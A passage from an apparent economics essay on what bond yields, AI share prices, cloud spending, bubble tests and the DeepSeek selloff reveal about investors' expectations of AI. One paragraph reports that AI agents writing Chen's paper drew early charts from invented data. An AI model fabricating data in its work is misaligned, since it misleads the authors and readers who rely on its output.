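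The post is also inconsistent about yields, implying in one place that 0.1 points of extra growth would lower them by 70 basis points and in another by 101. Bales assumes 30 basis points, which he thinks is at the upper end of AI's possible effect. On that assumption, a fall of 10 basis points means that an average release raised expected growth by about 0.03 points, or one point over 30 releases. That is more plausible than a loss of 1.47 points, but still ten times the boost from AI in the CBO's baseline.

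Andrews and Farboodi tested this explanation with credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. If US debt had become safer, the price of insuring it should have fallen. They found no strong pattern in the price of five-year swaps, although five-year Treasury yields did fall. But this test may be unable to detect the effect. Lustig's *America's Risky Debt* (2026) reports earlier work in which Treasury yields responded to news about government deficits while swap prices showed no systematic change. On days of large deficit news between 1997 and 2022, the ten-year yield rose by about 4.3 percentage points in total. Investors expected more inflation, wanted more compensation for holding long-term bonds, and paid a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries. A government that borrows in its own currency can let inflation shrink its debts without ever defaulting, so the price of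 default insurance would not reflect most of the risk.

Expected inflation is a better test, because Kung and colleagues think that AI optimism lowers it. If they are right, the gap between ordinary Treasury yields and TIPS yields, which roughly measures expected inflation, should have narrowed around the 17 dates when AI forecasts moved earlier. It narrowed only at longer maturities, where the change was marginally significant at the longest, and widened slightly at short ones. Around the other 13 dates, it narrowed at every maturity. These results only partly fit the government-debt explanation. That explanation also doesn't show why yields should rise around open-weight releases, which ought to help growth too.

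The argument works better for a moderate boom than for transformative AI, because it relies on rising wages that the government can tax. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, warns that average tax rates could fall if income shifts from workers to owners of capital. It adds that displaced workers may need more support, and that spending on older people could rise if they live longer. Congress could also give the windfall away, as it did when it cut taxes after the budget surpluses of the late 1990s.

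### How fragile is the evidence?

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether a few of the 17 dates drive their results. One concern was the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 came out. When they dropped any single date, the results were similar and remained at least marginally significant at some horizons. When they dropped two or three, yields still fell around the remaining dates, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. Yields also fell around the good-news releases in each of three periods, 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, though these estimates are less precise.

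They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news, and the fall remained significant at longer maturities. It was unusual compared with yield changes around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, technology conferences and Treasury auctions. These checks make it less likely that the fall was caused by other scheduled events that coincided with the labs' releases.

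Many of the releases are bunched together, so the sample has fewer independent events than releases. Five of the release dates fall between 30 January and 27 February 2025. If something else lowered yields that month, the regression would attribute the fall to the releases. The share-price fall linked to DeepSeek happened three days before the first of these five dates. President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, inside the windows for both Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1. Such shocks might average out over 30 evenly spaced dates, but they may not here, because much of the sample comes from a few busy stretches. The permutation test doesn't allow for this, because its random dates are less bunched than the real ones. The time-shift test does, and it gives weaker results.

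Yields start to fall two or three weeks before a model comes out, which also makes it harder to attribute the fall to the release. Rumours, company hints or reports from early users could explain the early decline, but the known cases of early access, such as METR's week with GPT-4.5, involve few testers, and it isn't obvious how their impressions would reach the world's largest bond market so quickly. The decline would also start early if the releases happened to follow something else that was already lowering yields.

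Christensen and Rudebusch found that estimates of the natural rate fell around major model releases. This offers some support because they used windows of only three days, but it is only partly independent evidence because they studied the same bond market in nearly the same years. The combined evidence makes it more likely than not that yields fell around closed releases for reasons connected with AI. It is too weak to establish the size of the effect, and it doesn't show whether investors became more or less optimistic about growth.

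We also can't tell from this pattern whether AI raises or lowers interest rates overall. In May 2026, after the sample ends, 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) blamed borrowing for AI infrastructure, along with inflation fears and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. The Dallas Fed (2026) reports that Wall Street expected AI-related companies to issue about $300 billion of investment-grade bonds during the year, mostly long-term. These bonds could add about an eighth as much interest-rate risk to the market as the Treasury's own borrowing. This pressure builds over months, so an event study of release dates would largely miss it.

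The 2026 releases allow a cleaner test because the labs, windows and Metaculus question were chosen before the data existed. If yields fall by a similar amount around those releases, chance will be a much less plausible explanation.

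## What do AI stock prices assume, and are they too high or too low?

Long-term bond yields barely respond to a moderate AI boom, so another place to look for investors' beliefs is the share prices of companies that sell AI models and the chips they run on. These prices are more closely tied to the technology but harder to interpret. In mid-November 2026 the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, was more than 11% below its level of early October. Yet that same week Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised more money in its first public share sale than any company before it. Whether such prices are too high or too low depends mostly on future profits, which are only loosely connected to how likely investors think transformative AI is.

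### Why faster growth can lower share prices

In an appendix to their 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called it futile to look for expectations about AI in share prices. One of their reasons is that AI would raise the discount rate as well as profits. A simple formula shows which effect is larger.

Suppose that what companies pay their shareholders grows at the same rate as people's spending, g, for ever and with no risk. The value of the whole stock market, as a multiple of this year's payments, is then

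P/D = A / (1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1 − γ)

Here β is the value today of a dollar next year to someone whose spending stays the same, and γ is again the dislike of uneven consumption. Growth enters twice. It makes next year's payment larger by a factor of 1 + g, and it makes each dollar of that payment less valuable by a factor of (1 + g)^γ, because the people who receive it are richer. With β at 0.96:

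| γ | Market value at 2% growth | Market value at 5% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 32 times yearly payments | 60 times |
| 1 | 24 times | 24 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 11 times |

Economists usually state the condition in terms of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another when interest rates change. Faster growth raises share prices if this elasticity, which equals 1/γ in the formula, is above one and lowers them if it is below one. The usual range for γ, from 0.5 to 5, gives elasticities from 0.2 to 2, so economists can't say whether news of an AI boom should make the market rise or fall. Chow and colleagues cite Cochrane's view that in practice faster growth lowers share prices. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) sets the elasticity to one, and in its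 model a claim on all future consumption costs 49.5 times a year's consumption whether AI booms are likely or impossible.

A company whose profits outgrow the economy could still gain. One commenter on the appendix suggested comparing chipmakers with the rest of the market, since a higher discount rate lowers the value of both. The commenter noted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had risen about 161% in less than a year, while Chow and colleagues had promised a cumulative 162% from betting on interest rates over a much longer period. The comparison removes only part of the discount rate's effect, because a higher rate reduces the value of later profits more. If the rate rises from 5% to 8%, a dollar of profit due in five years loses 13% of its value and a dollar due in 20 years loses 43%. Young AI companies expect most of their profits late, so their shares could fall relative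 to the market when investors became convinced that AI would transform the economy.

### Who would get the profits?

AI could also make the world much richer without enriching the owners of today's AI companies. If a law firm saves $1 million a year by using AI, and several labs sell models that can do the work, the firm might pay $50,000 for one and keep the rest of the savings. Wang and Chen argue more generally that if customers get the productivity gains, their suppliers' share prices may be too high even though the technology works. Chow and colleagues add that a government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI, and that OpenAI had at the time committed to a cap on profits.

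For most of the AI boom, investors also couldn't buy shares in the leading labs on a stock exchange. They could buy shares in chipmakers, cloud companies, or companies with a stake in a lab, so expectations about the labs were hard to infer from share prices. In early 2023, another commenter on the appendix tried to estimate them from Microsoft, which was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was rumoured to be capped at $105 billion, and Microsoft was worth about ten times its yearly revenue, so the commenter reckoned the deal could add $1 trillion, or 60%, to its value. But a reply pointed out that the multiple of ten applies to yearly revenue, and the $105 billion was a total. When Microsoft announced the deal, its shares rose by about 1%.

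Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 partly solved this problem. OpenAI is still unlisted, though investors expect it to list as early as next year.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

High prices for AI shares may partly reflect demand for insurance against losing one's income to AI. Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models how much this demand could add to the price.

In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI productivity. The leap raises total consumption by 50%, but most of the gain goes to the owners of private AI capital. The typical household's share of consumption halves, so it consumes 25% less than before. With γ set to 4, an extra dollar becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to the household. The dividends of listed AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times theirs. AI shares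 pay out most when the household is short of money, so it is willing to pay a lot for them beforehand.

| Yearly chance of the leap | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares | AI shares if 20% of leaps kill everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 |

In Chen's formula, the insurance motive accounts for nearly all of the valuation gap between AI shares and other shares. If the household could also buy stakes in the private AI capital, and so keep its share of consumption, it would be 50% richer after the leap. With a 1% yearly chance of the leap, AI shares would then be only about 4% more expensive than others, instead of twice as expensive.

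The model is more useful for showing that this motive could matter than for measuring it. Its shares cost 10 to 27 years of dividends, while the companies in the S&P 500 cost about 94 years of dividends in May 2026, so only the relative valuation of the model's two kinds of share is worth comparing with reality. Chen makes that comparison using the Nasdaq, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. He concedes that part of the difference comes from faster profit growth and that the S&P 500 is itself full of AI companies. The results are also very sensitive to the size of the leap. If total consumption rises tenfold and the household keeps only a twentieth of its share, the model gives no finite price for AI shares unless the government redistributes some of the gains.

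Chen says that AI agents wrote the paper, apart from a preface and most of one appendix. He gave them a page-and-a-half outline and 25 automated tests, picked the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. He also says that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written because of a flaw in his instructions, and that the agents drew early versions of the opening chart from invented data. The price formula passes a simple check, since it reproduces the table's figures for ordinary shares. The main idea comes from a 2012 paper by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas on how innovation displaces existing workers and firms.

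In Wachter and Wachter's model, an AI boom makes the typical investor richer, so AI shares pay out when money matters least and investors want a higher return for holding them. In Chen's model, the typical investor becomes poorer and accepts a lower return because the shares act as insurance. Economists disagree about bond yields for the same reason. We can't tell from share prices which model is right, because a high price could come from large expected profits or from strong demand for insurance.

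### Working backwards from a price

Although nobody can say what a company is worth without a forecast, anyone can work out what forecast would justify its price. Take a company worth $2 trillion whose investors want 10% a year. If it pays no dividends and issues no new shares, it has to be worth 2 × 1.1^10, or about $5.2 trillion, in ten years. Its price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by yearly profit per share, will probably have come down to something ordinary by then. At 25 times earnings, $5.2 trillion requires a yearly profit of about $207 billion. If 30 cents of every dollar of revenue is profit, that takes about $690 billion of revenue a year. In general,

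revenue needed = V × (1 + r)^T / (k × m)

where V is today's value, r the return investors want, T the number of years, k the later price-earnings ratio and m the profit margin.

Anthropic's listing makes it possible to do this for a leading lab with published figures. The company sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) put the final size of the offering at 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion, and the company raised another $26 billion in a private sale at the same price. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the company at about $1.1 trillion on existing shares and about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock. The larger figure is the better one to use because holders of those options and restricted shares will also have a claim on the profits. A private funding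 round in May had valued the company at $965 billion.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, so the offer price was 18 to 19 times revenue. At that price, investors who want a 10% annual return need Anthropic to be worth $3.9 trillion in late 2036. With the same ratio of 25 and margin of 30%, it would need yearly revenue of about $519 billion. The table changes one assumption at a time.

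| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in 2036 | Growth needed from $81 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $519 billion | 20% a year |
| Investor pays the first day's closing price, $97.17 | $607 billion | 22% a year |
| Company issues 3% more shares every year | $697 billion | 24% a year |
| Margin of 20% | $778 billion | 25% a year |
| Investors want 15% a year | $809 billion | 26% a year |
| Margin of 10% | $1,556 billion | 34% a year |

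The last row is close to Anthropic's recent results. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and adjusted operating income, which leaves out some costs, of $1.6 billion. That is a margin of about 10%. The price therefore relies less on extraordinary growth than on Anthropic raising its margin to roughly triple the early 2026 level.

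None of these rows requires transformative AI. Revenue of $519 billion is under 2% of current US GDP, and a company could reach it by 2036 even if economic growth stayed at its usual 2%. Even a correct price for Anthropic would therefore be weak evidence about the odds of explosive growth.

By the same arithmetic, Nvidia needs far less growth than Anthropic to justify its price. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells 2026) gives Nvidia's value as about $4.49 trillion in March 2026. The company's revenue in the quarter that ended in April was $81.6 billion, or about $326 billion a year, so it was worth roughly 14 times revenue. If half of that revenue is profit, the price-earnings ratio is about 28, and profits would have to grow by about 11% a year for a decade to give investors 10% a year. But Nvidia also has to keep unusually high margins while its largest customers design their own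 chips. If its margin fell to 30%, revenue would have to grow by about 17% a year.

### Spending by the cloud companies

Price-earnings ratios are a poor guide to the value of the large cloud companies while they are spending so much on data centres. If a company pays $200 billion for equipment with a four-year life, its cash falls by $200 billion in the first year but its profit falls by only $50 billion, because it spreads the cost over four years. As long as spending keeps rising, reported profits will be much higher than the cash available to shareholders.

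The table combines Wachter and Wachter's figures for capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) with Sarkar and Wells's market values for March 2026. The forecasts for 2026 date from June or earlier.

| Company | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2026 spending as a share of market value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $64 billion | $132 billion | $200 billion | 8.7% |
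| Meta | $31 billion | $72 billion | $135 billion | 8.2% |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $65 billion | $175 billion | 5.8% |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $91 billion | $180 billion | 4.9% |

With Oracle, the total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and the companies forecast $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure is 2.4% of American GDP, though some of the money goes abroad. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, but none of the companies had given official guidance for that year.

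They use these figures to infer what the companies' managers must believe. In their model, equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so spending $155 billion a year would have just maintained the $620 billion of equipment the companies had before the boom. The companies then learn that AI has become more productive and increase their equipment in proportion. They buy the extra equipment at once and replace a quarter of the larger total in each of the next three years. Spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which implies about $1,670 billion of equipment, or 2.7 times the earlier amount. The managers are therefore acting as if productivity in the AI sector had risen to 2.7 times its earlier level. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the figure would be 2.4, so the result doesn't depend much on the uncertain estimate for 2027.

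Wachter and Wachter calculate that if an AI sector producing about 3% of output became 2.7 times as productive, it would add about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year. This is several times what economists who study AI's effects task by task expect, but it would not transform the economy. An extra 0.8 points of growth would be very hard to spot in long-term interest rates, so record spending on data centres is compatible with unremarkable bond yields.

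Their larger estimates are less well supported. They assume a 50% chance of another equally large boom in each of two years, which gives a 25% chance of no more booms, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. GDP would be 5%, 20% or 58% higher, respectively. The spending data don't imply the 50%, which they chose because it represents the greatest uncertainty. For the years after 2030, they infer a 4% yearly chance of a boom from the S&P 500. Companies in the index pay about 1% of their value in dividends each year, so if investors want an 8% annual return after inflation, dividends must grow by 7% a year. The 8% includes an assumed 5-point reward for the risk of holding shares. With a 4-point reward, the yearly chance of a boom falls to about 3.3%. It would fall further if they counted the money companies return through share buybacks. Attributing all of the market's implied growth to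 AI is also a stretch.

Wachter and Wachter warn that the managers could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Firms may also overbuild knowingly, each hoping to win most of the market even though they can't all do so. When Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation assuming that every firm expects to be the only survivor, the implied productivity gain ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. The problem would remain, because the other firms' data centres would still exist and compete for the same customers.

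### Do statistical tests find a bubble?

Economists call a price a bubble when people pay more than the expected profits justify because they hope to resell at a still higher price. The excess has to keep growing for such buyers to earn their return, so a bubble should make the price accelerate. The usual test fits an equation in which today's price depends on yesterday's:

x(t) = μ + δ · x(t − 1) + recent changes + noise

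If δ is 1, price changes follow no pattern, but if δ is above 1, the price tends to gain more each day as it gets higher. With δ at 1.01, a price of $100 tends to gain $1 the next day and a price of $200 tends to gain $2. The test checks whether the estimated δ is above 1 by more than chance would explain.

Sarkar and Wells ran such a test on 12 companies linked to AI. The standard version assumes constant volatility, which is plainly false for these shares, and it found bubbles in 11 of the 12 between 2022 and 2026. It also found them in 10 of 11 between 2018 and 2020, which is hard to believe. Their own version, which lets volatility change over time, found bubble-like growth in six companies after 2022: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory-chip maker Micron. In Alphabet, TSMC and Micron, this growth began in September or October 2025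 and was still going on when the data ended in early 2026. The same method found none in the Nasdaq index after 2020, though it does detect the dot-com bubble, from April 1995 to September 2000.

The test uses a threshold that a company without a bubble would cross about one time in ten, so among 12 companies one false alarm is likely, but six are far too many to be chance. However, the test detects acceleration, which isn't the same as overpricing. In Nvidia's shares, it found a period of accelerating growth that began in November 2023, after unexpectedly good results, and ended in September 2024. But the shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, after the supposed bubble was over. An investor who sold at the first alarm would have missed much of the rise. Likewise, the test first signals a bubble in the Nasdaq in April 1995, but even at its lowest point after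 the dot-com crash, in 2002, the index was above its April 1995 level.

Accelerating profits can also trigger the test, which can't distinguish them from a bubble. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated share prices in an economy with no bubbles, where a new technology raises profit growth for some years before the effect fades. A widely used version of the test reported a bubble in 93 to 100% of the simulations.

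Chen and colleagues then used productivity, investment in information technology and the number of new patents to estimate how much of the real rise in prices technology would explain, and tested the remainder for a bubble. They found one from December 1999 to March 2000, but none in the AI rally from 2020 to 2025. However, an AI bubble would itself lead companies to invest more in information technology, so the adjustment would remove part of the bubble too. Chen and colleagues recognise this, and treat finding a bubble as strong evidence that one exists but finding none as only weak evidence against it. They also found that the relation between technology and prices changed over time, which makes the adjustment less reliable. Among individual companies, bubble-like growth remained in Tesla and Apple, though Sarkar and Wells had cleared Apple.

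Wang and Chen propose combining tests like these with measures of hype, share sales and the returns on data centres, but they don't apply their scheme to data. From published evidence, they judge that AI is a real revolution with bubbles in some places. They expect bubbles mainly in start-ups that build applications on other companies' models, in private valuations and in speculative data-centre projects, and they see the leading chipmakers as the best supported by profits. Sarkar and Wells, however, found their strongest signals among the chipmakers. The two views are compatible if chip profits have been accelerating. No one can run this kind of test on private start-ups, because they have no daily share price.

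### How a boom and a fall can happen without mistakes

A spectacular rise and crash in stock prices doesn't necessarily mean that investors were irrational. Wang and Chen draw on a 2009 model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, in which investors gradually learn how productive a new technology is. A simple formula illustrates two effects in the model. A company whose payments grow at a rate g forever is worth 1/(r − g) dollars for each dollar it will pay next year, where r is the return investors want.

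Suppose r is 10% and nobody knows whether an AI company's payments will grow at 2% or 8%. The share is worth $12.50 at 2% growth and $50 at 8%, so if the two are equally likely it is worth $31.25. If everyone knew that growth would be 5%, the midpoint, the share would be worth only $20. Uncertainty raises the price because the good outcome adds more than the bad one takes away.

While the technology is small, its success or failure hardly affects investors' other wealth, so they can spread the risk and ask for little extra return for bearing it. If it spreads through the whole economy, everyone's income comes to depend on it, and investors want a higher return. Suppose the return they require, r, rises to 12%. The two outcomes are now worth $10 and $25, and the share price falls 44% to $17.50, although nobody has changed their mind about the share's growth. This would look like a burst bubble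 in the data, but investors could not have avoided it, since they didn't know in advance whether the technology would spread.

The model makes it hard to conclude much from a crash alone. It is also easy to misuse, because it could explain almost any rise and fall afterwards. Wang and Chen also cite a 2019 study by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, which found that industries whose shares had risen sharply did not have lower average returns than others, but were more likely to crash. Steep rises in AI shares are therefore a reason to expect larger losses in bad cases, but they don't show that the shares are overpriced.

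### The case that AI shares are too cheap

The strongest evidence is revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second. Its offer price requires revenue to reach $519 billion within ten years. It would get there in six if its run-rate revenue doubled in the first year and then grew by 50%, 35%, 25%, 15% and 10%. Forecasters have also underestimated run-rate revenue. By the end of October, Anthropic alone had almost reached the $90 billion that superforecasters expected of it and OpenAI together by the end of 2026.

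An investor who thinks transformative AI is more likely than a stock's price implies may still have little reason to buy, because a dollar may be worth less to them in a transformed economy. Suppose that Anthropic would be worth $1.2 trillion today if it were certain that AI would have only ordinary effects, and $6 trillion if it were certain that AI would transform the economy and Anthropic would share in the gains. A value of $1.5 trillion then implies about a 6% chance of the second outcome, and an investor who puts the chance at 20% would value the company at almost $2.2 trillion. But if a dollar in the transformed economy is worth half as much to investors as a dollar in the ordinary one, the same $1.5 trillion implies a chance of about 17%, and the investor who puts it at 20% has almost no reason to buy.

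Demand for the offering is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day 17% above the offer price. A first-day rise of that size is ordinary for a new listing, and it happened while other AI shares were falling.

### The case that they are too dear

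The argument that Anthropic is overvalued rests on its costs. It has committed to spending about $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, which is 11 times its run-rate revenue. If spread evenly over ten years, that would be $90 billion a year, more than its current revenue. In the third quarter it added $5 billion of computing costs, and its revenue per dollar of computing capacity fell. Competition from much cheaper open-weight models limits how far a lab can raise its prices to cover these costs. Anthropic could therefore reach $519 billion of revenue and still be worth much less than $1.5 trillion.

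The cloud companies' AI investment has to earn a very high return. Wachter and Wachter assume that owners want 15% a year on AI equipment and that the equipment loses another 25% of its value a year through wear and obsolescence, so it must earn 40% of its value each year after running costs. On a stock of $1,670 billion, that is about $670 billion a year, some $420 billion more than the old stock had to earn. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion of annualised revenue in July 2026. The cloud companies also earn money from AI in advertising, search and office software, so the actual gap is smaller, but still large.

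Part of the demand cloud companies count on comes from the AI labs. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy. The labs depend on investors to pay for these purchases, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those who bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. If investors stopped funding the labs, the cloud companies would lose customers, and the chipmakers would lose orders from the cloud companies.

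Chipmakers' revenue could also fall even if AI succeeds, because it depends on how much equipment their customers add or replace each year. In Wachter and Wachter's mildest scenario, AI delivers all the productivity that managers now expect, but no further boom comes. The five companies then only replace old equipment, which costs $441 billion a year, about 40% of the estimate for 2027. Goldman Sachs, whose forecast Wang and Chen cite, instead expects yearly AI spending to double from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. Nvidia's stock price could be reasonable under Goldman's forecast and far too high in the mildest scenario.

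Anthropic's accounts will be better evidence than any of these projections, because until now no leading lab has had to publish its results every quarter. If revenue keeps growing by more than 20% a year and the margin rises towards 30%, the offer price will look low. If the margin stays near 10% because each new model needs more computing power than the last, Anthropic would need more than $1.5 trillion of revenue in 2036 to justify the price, about three times what it would need at a 30% margin.

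## Did investors overreact to DeepSeek in January 2025?

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. The company lost about $590 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors were worried about DeepSeek, a Chinese lab affiliated with a hedge fund, whose newest model seemed to match the best American ones at a small fraction of their cost. A year later Nvidia's shares were far above their old price. That doesn't prove investors overreacted, although many people concluded that it did. An overreaction has to reverse without further news, and there was a great deal of further news about Nvidia during that year.

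### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose open-weight model, on 26 December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The lab used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, less capable chips that Nvidia made for China because of American export controls, and the main training run took less than two months.

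The researchers disclosed that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning a cluster of chips year-round. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told reporters in February that DeepSeek also seemed to have trained on the output of some Western models, without giving specifics, according to Fortune (2025). If so, other companies had paid for part of what V3 could do.

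On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. News reports later gave $6 million as the cost of building R1, but nearly all of that was the cost of V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. R1 was produced through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a later estimate of about $294,000 for this training.

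The figure is credible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours on better chips. So DeepSeek did train a strong model with less than a tenth of the computing that Llama took. The mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with the whole budget of an American lab.

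### Who lost on 27 January

The table gives the change in each price from Friday's close to Monday's. Most of the figures come from Taboga, and those for Broadcom, Oracle and American Water Works come from Crossing Wall Street's *CWS Market Review* (2025).

| Share or index | Connection to AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | Sells AI chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Sells AI chips | −17.0% |
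| Oracle | Builds data centres | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | Builds models, buys and designs chips | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing, buys chips | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Rents out computing, buys chips | +0.2% |
| Meta | Builds open-weight models, buys chips | +1.9% |
| American Water Works | None to speak of | +6.8% |
| S&P 500 | | −1.5% |

About 70% of the companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, and the index fell only because the losers were so large. Among companies that supply electricity to data centres, Constellation Energy was down 20% by mid-afternoon and Vistra was down more than a quarter (McKenna 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). These losses suggest that investors expected the world to build fewer data centres. If they had only feared that a rival would take Nvidia's customers, they would have had little reason to sell power companies.

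### Why the fall came a month after the cost claim

DeepSeek published V3's cost figure on 26 December, and R1's test results and prices on 20 January. R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for its o1-preview reasoning model. Under the semi-strong form of market efficiency, Nvidia's share price should have reflected this information as soon as it was public, but the shares fell sharply only a month after the cost figure came out and a week after R1's release.

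The biggest change in the final week was that many more people had heard of DeepSeek. Its app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on Sunday 26 January, and US Google searches for the company peaked two days later. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of posts on that social network, dates the peak of public attention to 27 January. A popular rival app is bad news for OpenAI, but it is little evidence about how many chips the world will need.

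A defender of market efficiency could reply that investors had little reason to rely on the cost claim until outsiders had examined it. Taboga notes that prices moved only after analysts had published assessments and the first data on R1's use had come out. R1 was also more alarming than V3 because it matched o1, one of the best American reasoning models, on maths and science.

This reply holds only if investors changed their minds a great deal over one weekend. Suppose Nvidia would be worth a third less if DeepSeek's claims were true and had the consequences people feared. If investors put the chance of that at 10% on Friday and 60% on Monday, the price should fall by 17%. If they had already reached 40% by Friday, it should fall by only about 8%. It is hard to name any evidence from that weekend strong enough to justify the larger change.

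The episode is hard to reconcile with the semi-strong form of market efficiency, whether or not the 17% fall was too large. If the fall was the right response to facts that had been public for a week or more, Nvidia's price had been too high until then. If it was too large, the price on 27 January was too low. The price could have been right both before and after the fall only if important news arrived in between. The delay resembles the early weeks of COVID-19, when investors also had the main facts well before they sold.

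The week between R1's release and the American market's reaction also complicates event studies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists both dates but measures from the release. Björkegren likewise used the release dates of V3 and R1 in his study of bond yields around open-weight model releases. A researcher who picks 27 January because prices fell that day is certain to find a reaction, though that may still be the best date for measuring its size.

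### How much bad news does a 17% fall represent?

By the formula 1/(r − g), where r is the return investors want and g is the growth of payments, a share costs about 33 times next year's payment if the gap between r and g is 3 percentage points. After a 17% fall it costs about 28 times, which is the right price if the gap is 3.6 points. Investors would therefore sell at the lower price if they cut their forecast of growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, permanently. In general, a fall of a fraction f matches a cut in growth of

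(r − g) × f / (1 − f)

If the discount rate exceeds expected long-run growth by 2 percentage points, a 17% fall in price matches a cut of about 0.4 points in expected growth. If the gap is 5 points, the same fall matches a cut of about 1 point.

The same fall can look much larger. If r is 10% and g is 7%, it also matches a forecast that Nvidia will pay investors nothing for the next six or seven years and then return to its old path. Both descriptions are correct, and they show how much of the price depends on the distant future. (No company can grow by 7% forever, so these numbers stand in for a long period of fast growth that eventually slows.)

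Nobody can forecast a chipmaker's growth over several decades to within 0.6 percentage points, so the size of the fall can't show that investors overreacted. Whether they did depends on what DeepSeek's methods implied for chip demand, and people disagreed even about whether demand would go up or down.

### Fewer chips, or more use?

If a lab can train and run a good model with a tenth of the computing power, it may need only a tenth of the chips. On this view, the big technology companies planned to spend far too much, and the forecasts for their suppliers were also far too high.

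Some technology executives argued that cheaper AI would increase demand rather than reduce it. On the day of the fall, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the "Jevons paradox" and predicted that the use of AI would skyrocket. The paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many more uses for cheaper steam power. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wrote that "the markets are getting it wrong".

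Which view is right depends on how strongly use responds to cost. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the elasticity is ε and the computing needed for each task falls to a fraction k of what it was. If the price of a task falls in proportion, people run k^(−ε) times as many tasks, and the total computing they use changes by a factor of

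k^(1 − ε)

When ε is above 1, efficiency raises total use, and when it is below 1, efficiency lowers it.

The closest published estimates are for cloud computing. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects three, and the table applies them to a 90% fall in the computing needed per task.

| Elasticity | Where the estimate comes from | Tasks run | Total computing used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
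| 0.5 | A recent study of cloud prices | 3.2 times as many | 32% of the old level |
| 0.94 | Top of the range of averages in another recent study | 8.7 times as many | 87% |
| 1.2 | Early customers of Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 15.8 times as many | 158% |

The recent estimates seem to support the sellers, but they describe businesses renting ordinary computers, mostly for tasks they already had. Demand for AI in early 2025 was more like demand for cloud computing in its early years, when many uses did not yet exist, and the one estimate above 1 comes from that period. Elasticities also tend to be larger over several years than over a few months, because people need time to find new uses. In January 2025 it was reasonable to think that ε was above 1 for AI, but nobody had measured it.

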